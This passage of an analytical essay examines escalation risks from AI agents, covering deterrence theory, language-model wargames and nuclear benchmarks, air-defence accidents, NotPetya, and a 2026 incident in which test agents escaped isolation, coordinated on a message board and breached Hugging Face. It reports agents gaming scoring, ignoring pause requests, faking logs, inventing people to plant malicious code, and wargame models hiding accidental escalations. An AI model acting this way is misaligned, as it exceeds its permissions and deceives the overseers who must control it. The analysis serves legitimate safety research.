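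Scott Sagan replied that the large organisations that control nuclear weapons don't always act in their country's interest. Officers may favour a preventive war, leave weapons exposed because protecting them is inconvenient, or run complicated systems until one fails. His chapter *More Will Be Worse* warns that even help with safety could backfire if it persuades new nuclear states that they can safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He wanted the United States to share only technology that makes weapons safer without making them quicker to use. The same distinction seems sensible for autonomous agents, since an actor that trusts its safeguards may let its agents do more.

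Several of Waltz's premises fail when the weapons are software and the holders are not states:

- *The victim knows whom to punish.* A ballistic missile's path points back to where it came from. An attack through hijacked computers may point to somebody else.
- *The attacker has something to lose.* A government has cities and an army. An anonymous individual may offer nothing to retaliate against, and an armed group may want the retaliation because it would fall on its enemy's neighbour.
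- *Everyone knows how bad the war would be.* One nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The damage from a cyberattack is hard to predict, and an attacker can persuade itself that it will stay small.
- *The weapons spread slowly, to a few states.* Autonomous weapons offer export controls fewer choke points, and Altmann and Sauer think that minor powers, and perhaps non-state actors, could already have built crude versions in 2017. Selective proliferation would be very hard to arrange.

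Software is harder to destroy than a missile on the ground, because nobody can destroy every copy of a model in one strike. An actor with backups and spare computers therefore has less reason to fear that an attack will disarm it, although it may still lose access to an enemy network.

Sagan's argument also needs changes when the actor is one person with a laptop. That person has no generals lobbying for war, but Sagan's worry about accidents probably applies more strongly, because nobody else is checking the person's work.

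### What many holders could prevent

The optimists' best argument for many holders is that a surprise attack becomes much less useful. In a contest between two, a successful first strike can decide the outcome. With more holders, the attacker must disable everyone who might retaliate or face the rest while it is itself weakened. Suppose it has a 90% chance of disabling each of five opponents. If the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of disabling all five. But if all five run software with the same flaw, that chance might rise to 90%.

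The other holders could also punish whoever strikes first. Take the starting case of the strike-threshold model, where *a* is the loss from attacking an opponent that was waiting, *b* from being struck first and *c* from striking at the same time. Suppose now that bystanders impose a further loss of 30 on the side they consider the aggressor, and stay out if both strike at once. The threshold then depends on how well they judge:

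| Whom the bystanders punish | a | b | c | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 60 | 20% |
| Always the attacker | 40 | 100 | 60 | 50% |
| The attacker half the time, the victim otherwise | 25 | 115 | 60 | 31% |
| Always the victim, whom the attacker has framed | 10 | 130 | 60 | 13% |

Bystanders strongly discourage attacks when they can reliably identify the attacker, and in this model they help even when their attribution is no better than a coin toss. They do harm when an attacker can count on framing its victim, because each side then has more to fear from waiting. These results assume that an actor considering a strike expects to be a suspect, but Corra did not, and the punishment fell on Brenna.

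Bystanders can also mediate. The ambassadors of the great powers met in London during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 and helped keep those wars local. A neutral holder whose networks carried part of an attack might help contain a conflict by showing both sides where the traffic really came from, a role no one could fill if there were only two holders. But the evidence would have to arrive before the exchange ended, and both sides would have to believe that the neutral holder wasn't protecting an ally or its own agents.

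*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, a formal model of how states arm, negotiate and fight, finds that outside interventions raise the probability of conflict when they indiscriminately make war less destructive. If neutral firms promised to restore any network within a day, they would spare many people a long blackout, but they would also make an attack look less serious to a government considering one.

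## How people and language models behave in simulated crises

How far a crisis spreads depends on how readily each side answers one hostile act with another. Crises between armed states are too rare for researchers to measure this, so they simulate crises in *wargames*. Players act as a government or military staff, decide how to respond to a scenario and then deal with the consequences. The players used to be people, but now they are often language models. Researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one detail, but they can't reproduce the fear of being responsible for a real war.

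### People in crises with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, a milder version of the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz tested in surveys. Doing so raises the risk of fast mistakes, and the opponent's machines may miss the signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

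RAND calls the work exploratory. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players would have escalated with slower systems.

*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that other warnings about flash wars rested on literature reviews, invented scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS ran two crisis games in early 2023 as a controlled experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green State, which had to defend its ally Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

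The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence systems. The other knew only that Purple had AI. Purple's moves followed a script that neither group knew about. A maritime dispute led to limited missile strikes on Orange, and then to attacks on Green's own airfields and early-warning radars.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in overall strategy, the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack or the nuclear risk they expected. But the players who knew less about Purple's AI responded significantly harder to the final attacks, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate", though they still used conventional weapons.

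CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its games are weak evidence for this. With about 15 players in each group, a difference between the groups would need to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games included no crisis without AI for comparison. Purple also followed a fixed script, so nothing Green did could set off a chain of reactions.

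The stronger response to an unknown AI may matter more in practice, because governments would usually be in the position of the less informed group. As Horowitz notes, outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Machines could also calm a crisis, because a government can accept losing a machine more easily than losing a crew. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this "remote-controlled restraint". In otherwise identical wargames, he had national security professionals respond to the shootdown of an American military aircraft, randomly telling some that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, but every team that lost a crewed aircraft did.

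The contrast between none and all is striking, and it fits President Trump's decision to cancel airstrikes on Iran after the loss of a drone in June 2019. But US officials held back in the Cuban missile crisis even after losing a spy plane with a pilot aboard, so real leaders may be more cautious than players. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) also questioned whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way.

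Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make confrontations more frequent, because leaders risk less by starting one. Whether total fighting rises depends on the relative size of the two effects. If drones halved the branching ratio from 0.8 to 0.4, the average chain would shrink from 5 acts to about 1.7, and it would take three times as many first incidents to produce the same number of hostile acts.

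A drone is also a less impressive threat because it puts no crew at risk. When participants could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar aircraft without a crew, some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. RAND likewise concluded that crewed systems may deter better. A government that wants to impress its rival therefore has a reason to put people at risk, even though a mistake is harder to forgive when people are at risk.

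The games had different results, but they also tested different things. In RAND's game, the systems made decisions themselves, and players escalated because of them. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, and players, who decided how to respond to a loss, held back because the drones were machines. CSIS varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and they mostly behaved the same regardless. The most plausible reading is that losing a machine calms people who have time to decide on the reply. If an agent replies instead, the benefit depends on whether its rules treat a lost machine as less serious than a lost crew. Brenna's rule about three losses, for example, counted servers as losses.

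### Language models as national leaders

In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

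Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises with three later models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

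Each turn had three steps:

1. *Reflection.* The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. *Decision.* It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both actions took effect at the same time, so neither player could see the other's choice first. The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but the program gave each one a number. Hinting at nuclear weapons was 125, a small nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Territory then generally shifted towards the side with the higher number, and a lead of five points won the game.

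Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The deadline seems to have changed the results a great deal:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deadline games won | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
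| Average action, open-ended | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action, with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

These win rates exclude the games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it usually avoided escalation even as it lost ground, and its opponents began to discount its threats. When a deadline approached, it escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

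The win rates come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits at least as lopsided as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still occur about 6% of the time. The two results also aren't independent, since three of Claude's four deadline losses were wins for GPT-5.2. The change in GPT-5.2's average action is better evidence because it draws on many turns.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories. In one, both players read that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that whichever side hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government. A third concerned only mining rights that would expire after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 played it twice, and both times it used nuclear weapons and won. This suggests that a deadline can matter without a threat to survival, but two games are too few to be sure.

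Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward answers that seem harmless, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, such training would raise the threshold for escalation without ruling it out.

A simulated deadline also differs from a real one because nothing happens after the game ends. A player who is losing on the last turn has nothing left to protect and won't face the retaliation that a real leader would after using a nuclear weapon. A closer real-world parallel to the simulated deadline is a cyber foothold that the enemy is about to remove, because the holder permanently loses something by waiting, though the holder still has to live with the consequences of acting.

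### Nuclear use without concessions

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose an action of 450 or more on the scale, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. This count probably overstates use slightly, because it appears to include threats against cities, which rank higher than a small nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing 950 and 725. Claude never went beyond threatening to destroy cities.

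Nuclear attacks and threats at this level seldom made the opponent back down. Of the 28 that had a following turn, the opponent de-escalated after only 4. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

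Payne finds this lack of accommodation puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring may partly explain it, since peace had no value of its own and a player who conceded lost territory unless the opponent conceded more. The scenarios also included warnings that a player who backed down would lose its allies or invite challenges around the world. A model that never conceded may simply have followed the game's incentives, though it is still uncomfortable that nuclear weapons were an acceptable way to win.

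But the rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in an open-ended crisis, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and their game ended on turn 7, while two copies of Gemini reached nuclear use on turn 1. These are single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence about any one model, but they do count against the hope that copies of the same model would generally understand each other well enough to keep the peace.

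The models also reacted differently to the warning of an imminent nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini chose all-out war by turn 4, reasoning that its chance to strike first was closing. Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war Claude was trying to prevent. Claude began by returning its own forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In terms of the strike-threshold model, both had read that an attack was very likely and that waiting would be disastrous, but Claude doubted that an attack was that likely.

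### Accidents that looked deliberate

When a side chose an action at the nuclear level, Payne's program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher on the scale. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it, and the opponent saw a more aggressive act than the one announced. These accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Some instead planned to exploit the accident because it made them look willing to take risks. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidental escalations, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias".

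Payne compares this to a common human error, which is to explain other people's behaviour by their character and not by their circumstances. That may be too harsh on GPT-5.2. When Claude took an action above 200 on the scale, it went beyond its announced intention 60% to 70% of the time. Suppose that accidents affect 10% of a player's actions, and that the player deliberately exceeds its announcement in 60% of the rest. When its opponent sees an act that goes further than announced, the probability that it was an accident is

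$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 16\%$$

So the opponent is usually right to suspect intent when an action exceeds what the player announced. If the player deliberately exceeds its announcements only 5% of the time, the probability that such an action was an accident rises to 69%. An actor whose agents normally act as announced therefore has a much better chance of persuading others that a real malfunction was unintended.

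It would still have to explain itself quickly. In the tournament, a side had a whole turn to explain an accident before the other side could act again, while the agents of Aldia and Brenna had a second or two.

### A single question, asked 380,000 times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, tested how far a model's choices depend on the wording of a question and on chance. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

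In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Recommendations to use a nuclear weapon made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

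The benchmark results look very different from those of Payne's tournament, in which almost every game turned nuclear. The two mostly tested different models, but GPT-5.2 took part in both. In the benchmark, adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased its rate of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points. In Payne's deadline games, it reached at least 450 every time. Unlike a model answering a single question, a tournament player makes many decisions in each game, so it has more chances to escalate that far, and it may be losing to an opponent that has already escalated. The benchmark is probably a better guide to a model's first piece of advice, and Payne's games to what happens after a crisis has gone badly.

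Even a model's first recommendation can change from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The country the models advised affected their answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. They had no experts answer the same questions, so the benchmark can't show whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent than the models.

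The inconsistency has two effects when many holders use the same model. Copies will not always make the same mistake at the same moment, which makes the worst shared failures less likely. But an act that any one holder can take alone becomes more likely. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of runs on some question, and eight holders each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them receives that advice is

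$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

That is a reason to look at how often a model gives its most extreme answer, as well as its usual one.

### Would a model keep the human check?

Language models may also advise governments long before a crisis, when governments decide how much to automate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas of this kind. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy the weapons quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

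Each dilemma follows the structure of a standard two-player game. The researchers scored how often the two players, both run by the same model, reached the outcome with the highest total benefit. Across all the games, they did so 61% of the time. Three of the games correspond to versions of the delegation game, depending on how much a holder expects to lose if its own system misfires:

| Game | The matching choice about the human check | Average | Highest | Lowest |
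|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Removing it always pays | 47% | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Stag hunt | Keeping it pays if the rival does too | 57% | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Chicken | Each wants to be the only one to remove it | 77% | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) |

The stag hunt results are the most discouraging, because in that game each side does best if both cooperate. GPT-5.2 reached that outcome in only 31% of cases, compared with 59% in the prisoner's dilemma. Such a model might advise a government to deploy automated systems that the government itself expected to be dangerous, in case its rival deployed them too.

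When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time. Good scores therefore depend partly on the model being told that lives are at stake, which a technical summary of the options might leave out. Scores also fell by about six points on average when different models faced each other, and the most cooperative models' scores fell most. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote and screened the scenarios, though people usually agreed on which game a scenario represented.

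Cobben and colleagues then tested five ways to improve the results, using six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the average score by 31 percentage points. But promises led to more collisions in Chicken, where a collision is the worst outcome and happens when neither side gives way. The collision rate rose from 6% to 26% with non-binding messages and to 38% with contracts. The models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. A reassuring message from Aldia could similarly lead Brenna's agents to exploit it, at least in a contest where the side that yields loses.

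### The missing experiment

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. League and Dawson think nobody yet knows why such players escalate. The cause could be the model's training, the wording of the scenario or a score that rewards winning, and few experiments vary one of these while holding the others constant.

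These experiments with models mostly test what a player tends to do when it has a reason to use force. They hardly test the effects of speed. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn, and neither side gained anything by finishing first. An agent that must respond within two seconds would have to skip most of that reasoning, which might make it calmer or more aggressive. The experiments also provide little evidence about crises with many actors. Most have two players, so there are no bystanders to join in, no allies with standing orders and no third party to blame.

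A test in one setting will probably remain a poor guide to behavior in another. GPT-5.2 looked harmless until it faced a deadline, and models that cooperated when given a story became selfish when given only numbers. Scores will change with each new model, but there's no obvious reason for this sensitivity to disappear. A military that tested an agent only in calm, open-ended exercises could easily misjudge it.

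A direct test of machine-speed conflict would need many agents with different owners, acting in real time, and people who receive information late. It could run on a simulated network where each holder has something to protect and earns more from an undisturbed day than from defeating a neighbour. The researchers would start each run with a single ambiguous event, such as a mistyped scan, and count how many hostile acts each act triggers before anyone can intervene. They could then change one condition at a time:

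- *The number of holders*, for example 2, 5 and 20.
- *The human delay*, from approval of every act to a stop command that arrives after five minutes.
- *The mix of models*, from one model for everyone to a different one for each holder.
- *The origin of the first act*, with or without an outsider who hides behind someone else's machine.

Wang and Saxena's market simulation has some of these features. It varied the number of agents and how often they made decisions, but its agents traded shares and had no one to retaliate against. Incidents on real networks can involve many agents acting at full speed, but nobody controls the conditions or can rerun an incident with a slower agent.

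If replies are roughly independent, about 100 observed acts in each condition would be enough to distinguish a branching ratio of 0.8 from one of 1.2. Shared errors are harder to find, because copies of a model may all stay quiet until they meet the one kind of event they misread. If they misread one kind of event in ten, researchers would need to try about 30 kinds to have a 96% chance of seeing the error at least once. People would have to play the holders in at least some of the runs, because a simulated official who always reads the alert on time would remove the problem the experiment is meant to study.

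## What automated weapons, cyber operations and AI agents have done so far

Nobody has tested how many actors' autonomous agents would behave in a real crisis, so the best substitute is the record of real accidents and attacks. Automated air defences have shot down the wrong aircraft, states have attacked each other's networks for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations. These cases show how fast events moved, how long people took to understand them, and whether anyone retaliated, though none was a flash war.

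### Air defences that hit the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

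The Vincennes had Aegis, one of the most automated combat systems of its time, but people decided to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code. The investigators concluded that sailors under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, later wrote that he had assessed the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He did not pass this assessment on before the Vincennes fired.

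Iran's government believed the Americans had done it on purpose. It took its case to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice but did not openly attack American forces in response. About two weeks later, it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting, so its restraint may not be typical.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air and missile defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile homing in on a radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

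The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's warning equipment alerted the pilot, who fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Of the cases here, this comes closest to an exchange between automated systems, because one machine's reaction set off another's alarm. But a person chose to fire, and both sides were under the same command, which had no reason to continue the fight.

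On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had tightened the rules after the Tornado shootdown, and crews now kept their launchers on standby. In Scharre's account, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in self-defence. The officer thought that firing would require a further decision, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

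In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many chances for error, a failure rate that looked negligible in testing still produced three incidents in 11 days. Networks on which thousands of agents interact constantly also create many chances for error, so even a very low failure rate can produce incidents there.

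Human control didn't prevent two mistaken shootdowns. The crew of the USS Vincennes overrode good data when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, and a US Patriot crew accepted bad data when it shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003. In both cases, a short delay and a source that didn't share the error would probably have helped, which is consistent with the strike-threshold model's estimate of how much a second reading helps.

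### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

Governments have attacked each other's networks far more often than they have shot down each other's aircraft. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) examined 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 had fought each other in cyberspace. Most of the roughly 110 incidents they counted were minor, and none caused a war.

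Erica and Shawn Lonergan (2023) explain this restraint in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. A government often can't hit back in kind because getting into the right network may take months. Even if it has access, the effects of an attack are usually temporary and hard to predict, so a cyberattack is a poor way to hurt an enemy badly. Secrecy also helps, since a government that has not admitted an attack can stop without losing face, and the victim can pretend not to have noticed.

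There is at least one partial exception. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said had housed Hamas cyber operatives who had just attempted a cyberattack. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes that weekend, so the cyberattack did not start the fighting.

The obvious objection is that people made this record at human pace. Some of the Lonergans' reasons would survive a change to autonomous agents better than others:

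- *Preparation time* is the most vulnerable, because agents that find new ways in quickly would let a government reply the same day.
- *Limited effects* should hold up better. An agent that attacks faster doesn't necessarily do more damage, although a thousand small attacks at once might.
- *Room to look away* depends on an official who decides to ignore something. An agent with standing orders to retaliate has no such discretion unless its holder wrote it into the rules.

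The statistics are also less reassuring than they seem. If 110 independent incidents led to no wars, we can be 95% confident that the chance of war per incident was below about 3%. That limit was reassuring when there were ten incidents a year, but it would allow for many wars if agents caused thousands. Most of those incidents, though, would presumably be even more trivial than the old ones.

The objection about speed and Healey and Jervis's objection to the same record both weaken the evidence for calm, but neither is evidence that agents would escalate.

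### NotPetya

The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 moved at machine speed. Russian military intelligence released the program, which spread by itself and made computers unusable, through an update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. Andy Greenberg reports in *Sandworm* (2019) that it took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It then spread through the internal networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of servers, the drug maker Merck lost production, and the program even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

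It's unclear how much of NotPetya's foreign damage the attackers intended, but they are very unlikely to have wanted to hit Rosneft. The malware followed fixed instructions and could not detect that it had spread beyond Ukraine or halt in response, so it was not an autonomous agent in any meaningful sense.

The victims knew within minutes that something was wrong, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. The US government imposed sanctions the following month, and in 2020 prosecutors charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks. No government announced a military response, though some may have responded covertly, as they may have after any of these operations.

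NotPetya spread rapidly between machines, but every infection was part of one attack by one state, and as far as anyone knows, that attack provoked almost no further hostile acts. A program can therefore do billions of dollars of damage in a day without starting a cascade of attacks. If the companies it hit had run agents that disabled any machine that attacked them, many of those agents would have targeted other victims.

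### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents acting on a large scale without permission began in a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep each agent isolated from the internet and from the other agents. The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were:

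- *May.* During earlier training runs, an agent left a message for other agents on a shared server on 12 May, and others soon did the same. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool detected agents searching the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop.
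- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' traffic crashed the shared server. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and resumed the tests.
- *8 July.* Agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board.
- *10 July.* One agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed online, and shared them with the others.
- *11 July.* At 4:38 a.m. agents extracted secret data from Hugging Face's systems. By 4:07 p.m. they were running their own commands there.
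- *12 July.* Within 13 hours of taking over one machine, agents had administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.
- *13 July.* Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still active.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- *17 July.* OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 July.* At 12:03 p.m. an alarm drew attention to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m.
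- *20 July.* OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company, which had already revoked two of them. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI made this public on 21 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

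Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the correct answers but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they tried to find out more about the program on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this could not have raised their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

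The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in an assigned target. By the distinction used for Aldia and Brenna, the attack was an accident rather than inadvertent escalation, because the agents acted outside their instructions. Some recognised this. One noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents waited when one asked the group to hold, while others ignored requests to pause.

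The speed at which agents joined the attack should worry anyone who plans to run many copies of one model. Before the breakthrough on the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Once one agent had proved that the method worked, the share rose to over 90%. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model. They were joining a shared project, not responding to hostile acts, so this isn't direct evidence about the branching ratio. But it shows that hundreds of copies can turn to a new target within hours without any person telling them to.

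### Where the time went

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of the company's investigation, which recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Spread evenly over 11 to 13 July, that would be about one every 15 seconds. Nobody could have approved each action at that rate, but someone could have stopped the whole attack on the first afternoon.

OpenAI took less than six hours to shut down the tests after the alarm on 19 July, but much longer to understand the problem. The company had seen signs of it about eight weeks earlier, but the leaders handling the outage in early July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed or failed to act on several such warnings. A faster way to shut down the tests would have made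 little difference, because until 19 July nobody knew there was a reason to stop them.

Hugging Face responded more quickly, though the weekend timing helped the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that automated monitoring helped detect the intrusion and that AI analysis reconstructed it in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked analysis of the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

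But even a good reconstruction did not identify the attacker. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was or which model it ran on. It had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but OpenAI was also a customer, which could have explained the address.

Corra hid behind Brenna's machines, whereas OpenAI was not concealing anything when it asked about its own data on 17 July. It thought it might be a victim. If Hugging Face had belonged to one government and the agents to another, and the first government had called the second that day, the second would have sincerely denied responsibility and been wrong. Once the mistake came out, the first government would have reason to doubt the next denial too.

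Logs may not be conclusive either. METR estimates that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. Every example it found was small and easy to spot. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, which it considers a serious limitation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published version. The broad sequence of events seems reliable because Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records agree on it, but the agents' motives are less certain.

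### Other agents, other failures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

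The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, so the response was again fast once somebody knew. The alarm came from general security monitoring because the test itself had no live monitoring. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

The rate of about 8% (ten of 122 runs) does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled safeguards, and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. A faulty prompt also led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought that several cases came close and that avoiding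 harm had depended on an alert person.

Discovering a breach can take much longer. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The breaches dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In one, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

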